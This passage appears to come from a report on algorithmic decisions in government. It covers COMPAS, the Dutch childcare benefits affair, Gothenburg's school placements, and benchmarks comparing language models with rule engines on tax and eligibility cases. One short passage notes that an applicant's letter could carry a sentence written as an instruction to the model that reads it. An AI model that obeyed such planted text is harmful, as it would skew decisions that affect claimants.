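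Chance limits how well any method can predict. Sivak and colleagues simulated the randomness of conception and pregnancy and estimated that even an ideal model would score between 0.88 and 0.96 on the registers. Chance therefore doesn't explain much of the gap between 0.59 and a perfect score, and better data or methods might close some of it.

### What language models add to prediction

One team in the Dutch contest turned people's register histories into text and trained a language model on the text. The model scored 0.57, slightly below the decision trees. A transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies language models, also scored 0.57 after training on life histories written in symbols.

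*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) compared four language models with ordinary regression at predicting how satisfied people in 64 countries were with their lives. The language models captured the broad links between life satisfaction and income, health and education, but they were less accurate than the regressions and made their worst errors on the least satisfied people. That is a serious weakness in a tool for finding people who need help. However, all four were small or older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

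Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *LifeSentence*. They write out each event in a person's life as a short record and train a 24-billion-parameter language model on the sequence. They think conventional methods may lose accuracy by ignoring the order of events. This gets little support from the Dutch contest, where two models built to use that order did no better than decision trees, even with data on millions of people. They also think a language model can supplement a small survey with knowledge from its earlier training, which is plausible where data are scarce.

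None of this tests the strongest models of late 2026, though an office that must keep its data in-house, as Colorado's did, may not be able to use them. For now, there is little reason to rank cases with a language model when the facts are already in a table.

### Predicting who will reoffend

Courts in the United States use scores in much more serious decisions, such as whether to release a defendant. COMPAS, one of the most widely used scoring tools, uses a formula owned by a private company to turn the answers to 137 questions into a number from 1 to 10. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

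Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS in 2018 against people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. They recruited 400 participants online, showed each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, the participants were right 62 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent. Slightly under half of the defendants did reoffend, so always guessing "no" would have been right a little more than half the time. Dressel and Farid also built a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, and it did about as well as COMPAS.

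The two-fact formula is good evidence that most of the 137 questions added little accuracy. The comparison with people is less reliable, because participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, and judges rarely get that feedback. When *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment without feedback, the algorithms outperformed people more clearly.

### When prediction is the wrong basis for a decision

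Low accuracy is only part of the case against such scores. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue that predicting a person's future is often an illegitimate way to decide what happens to them. One reason is that a prediction does not identify a remedy. A score may correctly identify the pupils most likely to drop out, but a school also needs to know which pupils a tutor would help, and they may not be the same ones.

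They also object that the data rarely record what an agency cares about. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but it has records of arrests, which depend on where the police patrol. The housing office has the same problem if it treats past investigations as a record of past fraud. A forecast is also much harder for people to contest than a fact about themselves, such as the address Maria Lind could prove to the travel office, because nobody can prove that they will attend a court date next spring.

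The main reply is that officials make predictions anyway. A judge who releases one defendant and detains another is predicting what each will do, usually without writing down the reasons or learning whether the prediction was right. Rejecting a mediocre score makes matters worse if the person who decides instead is less accurate and less consistent. The experiments on reoffending give this reply some support, but they tested online volunteers, who are only a rough stand-in for judges.

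The reply is stronger when the decision needs a prediction. An office that can check only 500 of 10,000 claims has to choose which ones, and a score can direct those checks better than guesswork. Entitlement to the allowance doesn't need a prediction, because the law defines it by facts such as rent and income. Refusing someone because similar people have cheated would replace those facts with a guess, whether it came from a formula or an official. An office can sometimes avoid both scores and human judgement by choosing at random or offering help to everyone.

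In *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?*, Narayanan (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that a score's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people, so its harms can only be judged in the context of the organisation that uses it. Two Dutch cases give this argument considerable support.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

For much of the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority used a risk score to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should examine. Johan Hirschfeldt describes the system in *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), a book from the Brussels policy foundation FEPS. The score came from a machine-learning model trained on earlier applications that the authority had classed as correct or incorrect. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its risk category. The applicant's citizenship was one of several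 dozen indicators.

A model of this kind can reinforce its own mistakes. If staff examine foreign parents more often, they find more errors among them, the errors enter the training data, and the next version of the model ranks foreign parents as even higher risk. Random checks would have given the authority a way to notice this.

Most of the harm to families came after they were selected. The tax authority could make a parent repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake or missing paperwork, and many ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. It labelled many of them fraudsters, which also barred them from repaying in affordable instalments. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using applicants' nationality.

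Officials also selected families without the score, for instance by investigating everyone who used a suspected childcare agency, and these families faced the same demand for full repayment. Removing citizenship from the model would have made the selection less unfair but left the penalty unchanged. The worst part of the system, as with Robodebt, was a rule that people had written, in this case the one requiring full repayment.

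### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare score

Amsterdam set out to show that a city could use a risk score for welfare applications without repeating this. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry describes the city's system, Smart Check, as a tool to help staff decide whether an application merited investigation. Staff were still meant to make the decisions.

A city that wants a fair score first has to choose a definition of fairness, and reasonable definitions can conflict. The best-known example is the dispute over COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts that in 2016 ProPublica examined the scores of over 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been classed as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that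 a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending regardless of race.

Both statements can be true. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, a score flags 60 per cent of those who will reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it flags will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Rightly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
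| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Share of them wrongly flagged | 40% | 17% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but an innocent person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged. This gap comes from the groups' different base rates. No adjustment to the score can remove it while keeping the other two figures equal, so choosing which figures to equalise is a political decision.

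After Smart Check showed bias in testing, the city revised it and tried the new version on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by three news organisations. The Algorithm Register lists September 2023 as the system's end date. Guo and Geiger (2025) published *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* after the city had released several versions of the algorithm along with data on how it had assessed applicants.

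A correction that works on past applications may fail on new ones if the applicants differ, so the trial on live cases was useful. The result is discouraging because Amsterdam had invested heavily and followed much of the advice from critics of earlier systems, though one city's failure with one model does not prove that a fair score is impossible. But the city could measure the bias only because the score applied a fixed procedure to every application. Dropping the score left caseworkers to choose whom to investigate, and their own biases are harder to detect.

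### Deferred acceptance with three pupils and three schools

Allocation avoids some of these problems because it needs no forecast. A school-placement office already knows which schools families want and how many places each school has. The standard method is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962.

Suppose Amir, Beth and Cara apply to three schools, Park, Quay and Ridge, which have one place each. The pupils rank the schools, and the city's rules rank the pupils for each school.

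| Pupil | 1st choice | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Park | Quay | Ridge |
| Beth | Park | Ridge | Quay |
| Cara | Quay | Park | Ridge |

| School | Highest priority | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | Cara | Beth | Amir |
| Quay | Amir | Cara | Beth |
| Ridge | Amir | Beth | Cara |

In each round, every unplaced pupil applies to their favourite school among those that have not yet rejected them. Each school provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority and rejects the rest.

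1. Amir and Beth apply to Park, and Cara applies to Quay. Park keeps Beth and rejects Amir. Quay keeps Cara.
2. Amir applies to Quay. He has priority over Cara there, so Quay keeps him and rejects her.
3. Cara applies to Park, where she has priority over Beth. Park keeps Cara and rejects Beth.
4. Beth applies to Ridge, which has a free place.

Nobody is left to apply, so the provisional places become final. Amir goes to Quay, Beth to Ridge and Cara to Park.

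Gale and Shapley proved that the result is always stable, meaning that no pupil and school would both prefer each other to what they got. Beth would rather go to Park, for example, but Cara has priority there. This is because a pupil who prefers another school to their own must have applied to it earlier and been rejected for someone with higher priority. A school only replaces a pupil with one of higher priority, so its final pupil outranks the one it rejected.

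The result is also at least as good for every pupil as any other stable result. Some pupils might still do better by trading places. If Amir and Cara swapped schools, both would get their first choice. But Amir would then be at Park, where Beth has priority over him, and Beth would have a justified complaint. A city that wants to honour its priorities has to forbid the swap.

Later work proved that under deferred acceptance, pupils cannot gain by misreporting their preferences. This matters because under a simpler method, in which each school fills its place permanently in the first round, families who know the system well can exploit it at the expense of those who don't. Park would take Beth, Quay would take Cara, and Amir, who honestly put Park first, would end up at Ridge. He could have had Quay by pretending it was his first choice, whereas under deferred acceptance he gets Quay by telling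 the truth.

The guarantee assumes that families can list every school they would accept. Many cities limit the number of schools on the list, and a family that uses all its entries on popular schools may not get into any of them. The shorter the list, the more families have to consider their chances of admission as well as their preferences.

### The priorities are a political choice

The algorithm applies whatever priorities a city gives it. In Stockholm, siblings can get priority for the preschool class, according to the City of Stockholm's *Rules for decision on school placement*. When the city has to choose between other applicants, it uses relative proximity, which is the distance to an alternative school minus the distance to the school the family wants. The child with the highest figure gets the place, and if several children tie, the city's software puts them in random order.

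Suppose one child lives 400 metres from a school and 600 metres from the alternative, while another lives 900 metres from the school and 2,500 from the alternative. Relative proximity, the extra distance to the alternative, is 200 metres for the first child and 1,600 for the second, so the second child gets the place. A rule that favoured the nearest child would give it to the first. Relative proximity spares someone a long journey, but parents who live close to the school may find it hard to accept.

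Swedish law limits the choice. The administrative court in Gothenburg (Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg, 2024) noted that the Education Act leaves it mainly to each municipality to define "near home", considering factors such as the pupils' ages and the other schools available. But the act does not let a municipality favour children only because they live nearest a school. Priority by distance can also favour families who can afford to live near a popular school, while a lottery or reserved places would spread the chances differently. Deferred acceptance works equally well with any of these rules.

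### Gothenburg's school placements

In spring 2020 Gothenburg used a new computer system to assign school places to about 12,000 pupils, a job administrators had previously done by hand in spreadsheets. The city's rules required the distance to school to be measured along walking or cycling routes (Göteborgs Stad, *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan*, 2020), but the system measured it in a straight line. A wide river divides Gothenburg, so a school that looked close on the map could be a tram, a bus and a ferry away. About a hundred children from one central district received places on the opposite bank.

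One wrong distance can affect children who live nowhere near the river. In the example above, suppose a straight-line measurement wrongly puts Cara ahead of Amir at Quay. Park still rejects Amir in the first round, but now Quay rejects him too, and he goes to Ridge. Beth keeps Park and Cara keeps Quay, so one error has changed all three placements. Beth and Cara have no reason to complain, since both got their first choice, and Amir's letter gives only the name of his school, which doesn't show him the error.

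According to preliminary figures from Göteborgs Stad, the share of pupils who got none of their choices rose from 4 to 13 per cent, although families could list five schools instead of three. About 875 families appealed and 2,500 asked for a different school. The city apologised and began offering new places to children whose schools were too far away. It later offered places to 450 children whose schools were more than eight kilometres from home, its limit for the oldest pupils.

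Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher and former lawyer whose son was among the pupils, describes the case in *Algorithmic Rule*. She sued the city, but its auditors confirmed the main points of her account in March 2021. They found that the school authority had ignored warnings from head teachers and the software's developers about straight-line distances. It had also entered wrong addresses for some schools and given too little weight to parents' wishes. Staff had made only a few spot checks before sending out the decisions, partly because the authority feared they might be tempted to alter individual placements. The auditors gave the responsible committee their most serious level of criticism, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021).

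The fear of tampering had some basis. Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020) reports that an outside review found parents, managers and politicians had put improper pressure on case officers over placements. No pupil in the reviewers' sample had gained a place that way, but instructions had changed partway through the work, so officers had not treated all cases alike. The authority could have guarded against both problems by testing the results before anyone saw the names. A list of pupils whose walking route was much longer than the straight-line distance would have exposed the fault in minutes.

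Kronblad sued in May 2020. She asked the court to rule that the code was unlawful, which would have required the city to redo every placement, and did not ask for a different school for her son. She argued that the system ignored walking distances and parents' wishes, and that it made the decisions automatically, which Swedish municipalities were not yet allowed to do. The city replied that the software had only supported human decisions but, according to Kronblad, offered no evidence for this.

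The administrative court ruled that she had to prove her claims. In an article published by FEPS (2025), she recalls asking the city for the algorithm in about 20 emails without receiving it. She had therefore reconstructed how it worked from the placements. The court found her analysis insufficient and did not ask the city for the code. After the appeal court declined to hear the case, she sent the auditors' report to the Supreme Administrative Court, which also declined, without giving reasons, so no court ever examined the algorithm.

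By Kronblad's count, about 700 children spent all of lower secondary school at the wrong school. The Stockholm School of Economics' *Tech seminar* (2022) page says over 1,000 were originally misplaced. The city has since reduced its distance limit for the oldest pupils from eight kilometres to six, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Nya regler för skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola* (2020). Swedish law has let municipalities fully automate such decisions since July 2022. A parent who sued today could no longer object to the automation itself, but would still need the code, or a court willing to ask for it, to prove the distances were wrong.

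## Language models and rule engines tested on the same cases

All the tools described so far need someone to program the rules first, and Gothenburg's straight-line distances show how that can go wrong. A language model can read the rules as published. If it also applied them correctly, an office could skip the programming and give each case to the model. The fairest test is to run a language model and a rule engine on the same cases with known answers. Tax returns suit this well because every line has one correct figure.

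### Tax returns in 2025 and 2026

Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) published 51 invented US federal returns for tax year 2024 in *TaxCalcBench*. The returns were fairly simple, with wages, self-employment, dividends and credits for children. The models received all the facts in labelled fields rather than in documents, so they only had to calculate. The strict score counted a return as correct only if every checked line matched to the dollar. The lenient score allowed a difference of up to $5 on each line.

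The best of the four models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 32 per cent on the strict measure and 52 per cent on the lenient one. It got 81 per cent of individual lines right, but a mistake on one line carries through to the lines that depend on it.

Many of the near misses had the same cause. For a taxable income of $26,000, Claude Opus 4 applied the tax rates directly:

10% × $16,550 + 12% × $9,450 = $2,789

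The official instructions require taxpayers with incomes below $100,000 to use a printed table instead. For a head of household, like this taxpayer, the table gives a tax of $2,792 on any income from $26,000 up to $26,050, which is the tax on the middle of that band. The model's method was reasonable but not the one the rules prescribe. Models also made larger mistakes. They misjudged who qualified for credits, and one used the wrong poverty threshold and then filled in two further forms incorrectly.

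Bock and colleagues work for Column Tax, whose own tax engine verified the correct answers. They assumed a baseline of 100 per cent for conventional software rather than measuring it.

More than a year later, in *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark to compare two ways of working with the leading models of September 2026. In one, the model filled in each return itself, with or without web search. In the other, the model wrote a program from the official forms and instructions, with a small function for each line, and the program calculated the returns.

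Han and colleagues also had the models repair their programs. They ran each program on a separate set of sample returns, at most two for each form, and gave the model the errors to fix. One method let the model revise the whole program, and the other let it revise only the functions that produced the wrong lines. The table gives the percentage of tax year 2025 returns that were correct. Where there are two figures, the first is the strict score and the second is the lenient score. The two scores were the same for the programs in this table.

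| Model | Alone | With web search | First program | Whole program repaired | Wrong lines repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38 / 54 | 66 / 78 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 / 50 | 64 / 76 | 52.5 | 95 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40 / 50 | 48 / 64 | 55 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 6 / 12 | not reported | 62.5 | 95 | 85 |

Once repaired, the formal program beat the same model working alone on both scores in every case, even when the model could search the web. Web search helped a good deal, probably because it let the models find current tables and thresholds. But GPT-6 with web search still got a third of the returns wrong on the strict score, and more than a fifth on the lenient one.

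An untested program was much less reliable. Opus 5.5's first program got 52.5 per cent of returns right, fewer than the model got right when it searched the web and filled in the returns itself. Qwen 3.6 8B, a small model that an office could run on its own computers, never produced a program that got a single return right. Repair sometimes made results worse. GPT-6's first program got every 2024 return right, but the method that revised the whole program ended with 86 per cent right. A single incorrect function, the one for the refund, made GPT-5.5's program get every return with a refund wrong.

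The perfect score needs some qualification. The paper reports 51 test returns, but its percentages for 2025 fit 50 returns for the models alone and 40 for the programs, so the two groups did not face exactly the same cases. The instructions for repair also mentioned TaxCalcBench's rounding, which gave the programs some help on this test. And the test returns covered only about 73 per cent of the branches in the reference programs, so a program could score 100 per cent and still have mistakes in the rest. These problems could explain a small gap, such as the one between Fable 5.1's 64 per cent alone and 72.5 per cent with a program, but are unlikely to explain GPT-6's.

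Han and colleagues also compared 50 of Opus 5.5's functions with the reference versions and tried to prove mathematically that each pair would always give the same result. They succeeded for 43. Opus 5.5 had made mistakes in six of the other seven. In one, it had left a colon off the label of a field, so the program never counted a husband or wife as over 65. In the seventh, the mistake was in the reference version, which used $400,000 for certain widowed taxpayers where the instructions specify $200,000.

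The test shows that a language model is more useful for writing a program once, with tests, than for working out each return afresh. It does not show that an office can do without language models, because they wrote the programs in the test. Programs written this way also raise the questions about checking that came up with the Dutch permit rules.

### Rules with exceptions to exceptions

Unlike tax returns, many eligibility rules involve almost no arithmetic, but they have exceptions that are easy to lose track of. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested language models on 225 scenarios of this kind. Ninety-nine concerned the English language and Life in the UK test requirements for British citizenship, 68 concerned an invented law on spacecraft crews, and 58 concerned an invented insurance policy for construction projects. Each model received the full text of the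 rules, with the facts in labelled fields, and answered yes or no.

The strongest models got every citizenship scenario right. They had more trouble with the spacecraft law, which treats the flight requirement as follows:

- A crew member needs at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- People aged 60 or over are exempt.
- That exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
- Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission.

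If R means having the hours and the licence, S being 60 or over, O an orbital mission and V having 1,000 hours, a person satisfies the requirement when this is true:

R ∨ (S ∧ ¬O) ∨ V

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence fails R and S but satisfies V, and therefore passes. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this person every time. It got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right (90 per cent), and all seven mistakes were refusals of people who qualified. When Simpson and colleagues ran those seven scenarios ten times each, it was wrong all 70 times, so taking the majority answer from several runs would not have caught these errors. GPT-5.4 got all 68 scenarios right.

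Simpson and colleagues then tried to fix the problem with a prompt that warned Opus 4.6 about chains of exceptions and told it to consider each exemption independently. The model wrongly refused four people instead of seven, but it now approved 20 who did not qualify, including someone with 499 flight hours, and its accuracy fell to 65 per cent. The prompt's advice was correct, which makes the result more worrying for an office that hopes to fix mistakes by adding instructions. But this was a single prompt, and GPT-5.4 made only one mistake with it, so other prompts or models might do better.

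All three authors work for Aethis, which develops and sells the rule engine they compared with the models. The engine scored 225 out of 225, but they graded it against the answers its own rules produce, so it would have scored 100 per cent even if those rules had misread the law. An immigration solicitor wrote the citizenship scenarios, and an author who is not a lawyer wrote the insurance ones. The models' scores are more informative, because the models could fail. In early 2026 some leading models made consistent mistakes with nested exceptions, though only in the two invented sets of rules.

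### Accuracy that changes under the same model name

When Simpson and colleagues repeated the tests in April 2026, most of these failures had disappeared. Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right with the same prompt. GPT-5.4 had missed two of the 58 insurance scenarios in March but missed none in April, even with 16 new ones added. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60 correct on the spacecraft scenarios, which could be chance. The model names had not changed, and neither company had announced a new version. Simpson and colleagues could not retest a fourth model, GPT-5.3, because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

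Most of the changes were improvements, but an office that approved a model based on its March results would have been using a different system in April without knowing it. The next change might make the model worse at applying the rule the office depends on. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has altered the model, its settings or the software around it.

The testers' own software can also be at fault. Simpson and colleagues had earlier reported a score of 27 per cent for GPT-5.3 on a small set of insurance scenarios, but corrected it to 64 per cent after finding that their software had cut off some answers. They also withdrew a result about GPT-5.4 that they could not reproduce. An office that reruns a fixed set of cases every week would at least notice that something had changed, whatever the cause.

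The original scenarios had become too easy, so Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 harder ones for the insurance policy. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right when set to reason briefly before answering, and 19 at its default setting. Sonnet 4.6 also got 19, and the newer Claude Opus 4.7 got 18. These models are all older than the ones that Han and colleagues tested. There is therefore only weak evidence that a rule engine is more accurate than the strongest current models on short eligibility rules, and the case for using one for such rules depends more on the consistency of its answers.

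### An outside test with 949 legal questions

Simpson and colleagues also ran a test that their engine could fail. They took nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks that other researchers wrote, and set aside 949 cases. The cases were ordinary text, which a rule engine cannot process, so Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts and the engine applied the rule to them. The test compared this hybrid system with a model that read the rule and the case and answered directly.

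Simpson and colleagues chose three of the tasks because their rules combined several conditions, as the American rule on hearsay evidence does. They picked the other six at random, most of which involved deciding whether a clause or a message fitted one description. The table shows how many cases each system got right.

| System | All 949 cases | Three chosen tasks (99 cases) | Six random tasks (850 cases) |
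|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 with the engine | 900 (95%) | 96 (97%) | 804 (95%) |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 879 (93%) | 88 (89%) | 791 (93%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 871 (92%) | 75 (76%) | 796 (94%) |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 595 (63%) | 89 (90%) | 506 (60%) |

The engine helped Sonnet 4.6 a great deal on the three chosen tasks, but Simpson and colleagues had refined their guidance for those tasks while looking at the cases they later used for scoring, which probably inflated the gain. They avoided this for the random tasks, where the hybrid led the two Claude models by only 8 and 13 cases out of 850, differences that could easily be chance.

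GPT-5.4's low total was due more to the prompt than to the model. LegalBench's standard prompts include a few solved examples, and with them GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 304 of 308 questions about one kind of contract clause. Without the examples, its score on the 154 of these questions that counted rose from 83 to 143, compared with 150 for the hybrid.

The gain from the engine also depended on which model read the facts. In a larger set of 94 hearsay cases, adding the engine raised Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by 14 percentage points but Opus 4.7's by only 3. A rule engine seems to help most when a rule has several conditions and the model cannot reliably combine them itself. It can add little when the only question is what one sentence means.

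### Knowing when not to answer

An accuracy score usually assumes that a correct answer is available. It may not be available in a government office, because a letter omits a fact or the search tool has not found the right regulation. When GPT-4o filled in Georgia's food aid rules, the answer was not available, and the model entered a wrong period instead of leaving the slot empty.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) measured how often models do this. The test used 5,314 passages from American court opinions, each citing an earlier case. The model had to choose which of five statements described what the earlier case had decided. Demir then replaced the correct statement with a similar but wrong one for 1,670 of the passages, and added "none of these" as a sixth option throughout.

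Six generative language models, which write out an answer, still chose a wrong statement in 38 to 86 per cent of those 1,670 passages. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate, and it had got 88 per cent of the original questions right. An office that checked only that 88 per cent score would not know that the model picks a wrong authority more than a third of the time when the right one is missing. But Demir ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, and most were small and cheap. Stronger models with more time to reason might abstain more often.

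Demir also tested decision models, a new kind of system that is built on a language model but returns a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious of these, Jev, chose a wrong statement in 30 per cent of the altered passages. It also answered "none of these" for 26 per cent of the passages where the correct statement was present, compared with less than 8 per cent for every generative model. Compared with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Jev avoided about 130 wrong choices in the altered passages but made at least 660 more unnecessary abstentions in the others, or about five for each wrong choice avoided. That is a good trade if a wrong citation could deprive someone of a benefit and an abstention takes up two minutes of an official's time, but a poor one if it takes up an hour. The number of wrong citations fell by half when Demir accepted a generative model's answer only if a decision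 model agreed.

A rule engine can also mishandle missing information. One that treats every unproven condition as false would refuse citizenship to the abandoned newborn. But a designer can allow a condition to be true, false or unknown, and program the engine to stop every time an unknown condition would affect the result. The office can give a language model the same instruction, but has to measure how often the model follows it.

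### Whether an argument can change the result

Claimants and employers supply facts and also argue their cases. A rule engine accepts only the facts its rules mention, so a well-written plea has no effect on it. A language model processes the facts and the plea as one text, so the plea can affect its output.

None of these tests measured how much difference that makes. Simpson and colleagues supplied the facts in labelled fields, and the tax returns contained no arguments. The closest evidence is the prompt that reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy to 65 per cent. It included a general reminder about exemptions, and the model then approved an applicant who was one flight hour short of the minimum. The testers gave that reminder as an instruction, and a model might give less weight to the same words in an applicant's letter. But applicants have good reason to stress exemptions, and some will do it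 skilfully. A letter could also contain a sentence written as an instruction to the model.

An office could use matched cases to test whether persuasive writing changes a model's decisions. It would give the model the same facts in neutral wording, then with a persuasive letter from the claimant, then with one from the employer. If the rule leaves no room for judgement, any change in the decision is an error. If the rule uses an open-textured term such as "reasonable", a good argument ought to count, and people who decide such questions are supposed to listen to both sides. But a claimant with a lawyer, or with a better language model to write the letter, could then get a different result from someone in the same position who writes badly.

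### A hybrid system, step by step

A hybrid system at least partly keeps the argument from influencing the decision. Suppose a tenant writes to the invented housing office: "My sister moved out on 14 June, so I now pay the full €900 a month myself."

1. The language model extracts the facts into a fixed list, with the words that support each one. It records that the sister left on 14 June and that the tenant pays €900. It marks the number of other adults in the flat as "not stated", because the letter does not rule out a third flatmate.
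2. An official compares each fact with the letter, corrects any mistakes and obtains what is missing, from a register or by asking the tenant. The official also settles any open-textured question, such as whether two people are living as a couple.
3. The rule engine applies the rules to the confirmed facts, calculates the allowance and prints its reasons.
4. The language model rewrites those reasons as a letter in plain language. The office attaches the engine's own list, so that the tenant can see the real basis of the decision if the letter misstates it.

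The blank in the first step matters because, if the model had guessed that the tenant now lives alone, the engine would have calculated the wrong allowance without any sign of a problem.

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested a system with the first and third of these steps. They used 100 invented cases under nine sections of the US tax code, which earlier researchers had simplified and translated by hand into Prolog, a language for logic programs. An answer was correct if it matched the true tax to the nearest dollar. If a program failed to run within ten seconds, the case counted as unanswered and would go to a human expert. These are the results for GPT-5, a model from 2025:

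| What GPT-5 did | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated the tax itself | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| Calculated it twice, with an answer only if both results agreed | 73 | 9 | 18 |
| Wrote both the rules and the facts as a program | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| Wrote only the facts, using rules that people had written | 86 | 9 | 5 |

The hybrid in the last row got the most cases right, but unlike the others, it gave GPT-5 five similar cases that people had already translated. GPT-5 did worse when it wrote the rules afresh for each case than when it calculated the tax directly. This fits the results of Han and colleagues, whose programs were often poor when untested but good once repaired.

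Good rules also made up for a weaker model. The older GPT-4.1 got 48 cases right on its own and 87 with the hand-written rules, which was more than GPT-5 got right without them.

Jurayj and colleagues estimated what the errors would cost a tax preparation firm that paid for its own mistakes. They charged the full amount of any overpayment, 20 per cent of any large underpayment, and $270 for each unanswered case, which is the official estimate of what an average American spends on filing. GPT-5 alone cost $299 a return, more than sending every case to an expert, although the estimate is very uncertain. The hybrid cost about $16 a return, of which $13.50 came from the five unanswered cases. The formula charges nothing for small underpayments, which may suit a taxpayer but would be unacceptable to a tax authority or a benefits office.

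The correct answers in this test came from the same hand-written rules that the hybrid used, so the hybrid's 14 failures must have come from GPT-5's translation of the facts. No official checked the translated facts before the program ran. Such a check might have caught some of the nine wrong answers.

### How small reading errors add up

Reading the facts is the weak point of a hybrid system. Suppose a decision needs ten facts from a letter and the model reads each one correctly 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is:

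0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

If a model reads each fact with 98 per cent accuracy and its errors are independent, almost one in five claims with ten facts would contain a wrong one. With 20 facts, the chance that all are right falls to 67 per cent. For all ten facts to be right 98 per cent of the time, the model would have to read each one with 99.8 per cent accuracy.

The official's check can make up most of the difference, but only if it is thorough. The housing office has 1,800 claims a year that depend on documents. With ten facts in each, the results would be:

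| Errors the official catches | Remaining error rate per fact | All ten facts right | Claims with a wrong fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 82% | 329 |
| Half | 1% | 90% | 172 |
| Nine in ten | 0.2% | 98% | 36 |

An official who sees 98 correct facts out of every 100 may start approving them without looking, so the office should not assume that the bottom row applies. It could measure how often officials catch errors by inserting a few deliberate ones and removing them before any decision goes out.

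The calculation may be too pessimistic. Errors tend to cluster in vague or badly scanned letters, which would leave more of the other claims free of errors, and some wrong facts don't change the result. A language model that decides the case alone has to read the same ten facts and also apply the rule, so the calculation is a reason to check the facts rather than to drop the rule engine.

It also shows the limits of tests on clean data such as TaxCalcBench and the 225 scenarios, which gave every system the facts in labelled fields. A rule engine that scores 100 per cent on such cases will be only as accurate in an office as the facts it receives.

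### Cost, speed, repeatability and maintenance

Simpson and colleagues report the cost and speed of their engine and of GPT-5.4, but the engine's figures exclude the cost of writing the rules.

| | Rule engine | Language model deciding alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one decision | Close to zero | About 2 US cents |
| Time for one decision | Under a thousandth of a second | 2 to 5 seconds |
| Same facts a month later | Same answer, unless someone has edited the rules | Usually the same, but the model may have changed |
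| When the law changes | Someone edits the rules and tests them | Someone supplies the new text and tests the model |

A language model could decide the housing office's 7,500 routine claims at 2 cents each, or $150 a year, so the running costs hardly matter. Nor would a five-second delay matter to someone waiting for an allowance. Speed matters more when an office wants to recalculate millions of cases to see what a proposed change in the law would do.

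Building the rules is the larger expense. Han and colleagues report that Direct File, a free filing system that the US tax authority ran, cost $16 million and took more than two years to build. Their method suggests that language models could make such work much faster, but they do not report what it would cost to have experts check more than 10,000 lines of code. A national tax or benefit can spread the cost over millions of decisions, but a small permit scheme with 200 applications a year may never recover it. For a scheme that small, it could be better to have an official use a language model to find the relevant passages.

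The engine's repeatability is an advantage when auditors review past decisions. If an office has kept the old rules, an auditor can rerun a decision from two years ago, find the faulty rule and identify everyone it affected. With a model that a company hosts, the version that made the decision may no longer exist, as happened with GPT-5.3 within weeks. Repeatable answers can still be wrong. Robodebt's program repeated its error hundreds of thousands of times, and Opus 4.6 gave the same wrong answers in 70 runs out of 70.

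An office can avoid this by running an open model on its own computers, where nobody else can change it, but open models are usually weaker than closed ones. Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models, got 6 per cent of the tax returns right on its own, compared with 38 to 40 per cent for the three leading closed models. But the best program Kimi K3 wrote scored 95 per cent, so an office could use an open model to write the rules and then decide cases without it.

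With a language model, nobody has to rewrite code when the law changes, which looks like the best argument for using one. XCON's maintainers spent years on such work. But the office still has to test whether the model applies the new law correctly, which requires a set of cases with agreed answers. It has to repeat the test whenever the company changes the model or the legislature changes the law. Writing those cases means deciding what the law requires in each of them, which is already much of the work of building a rule engine.

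## Checks, appeals and the law that applies to each tool

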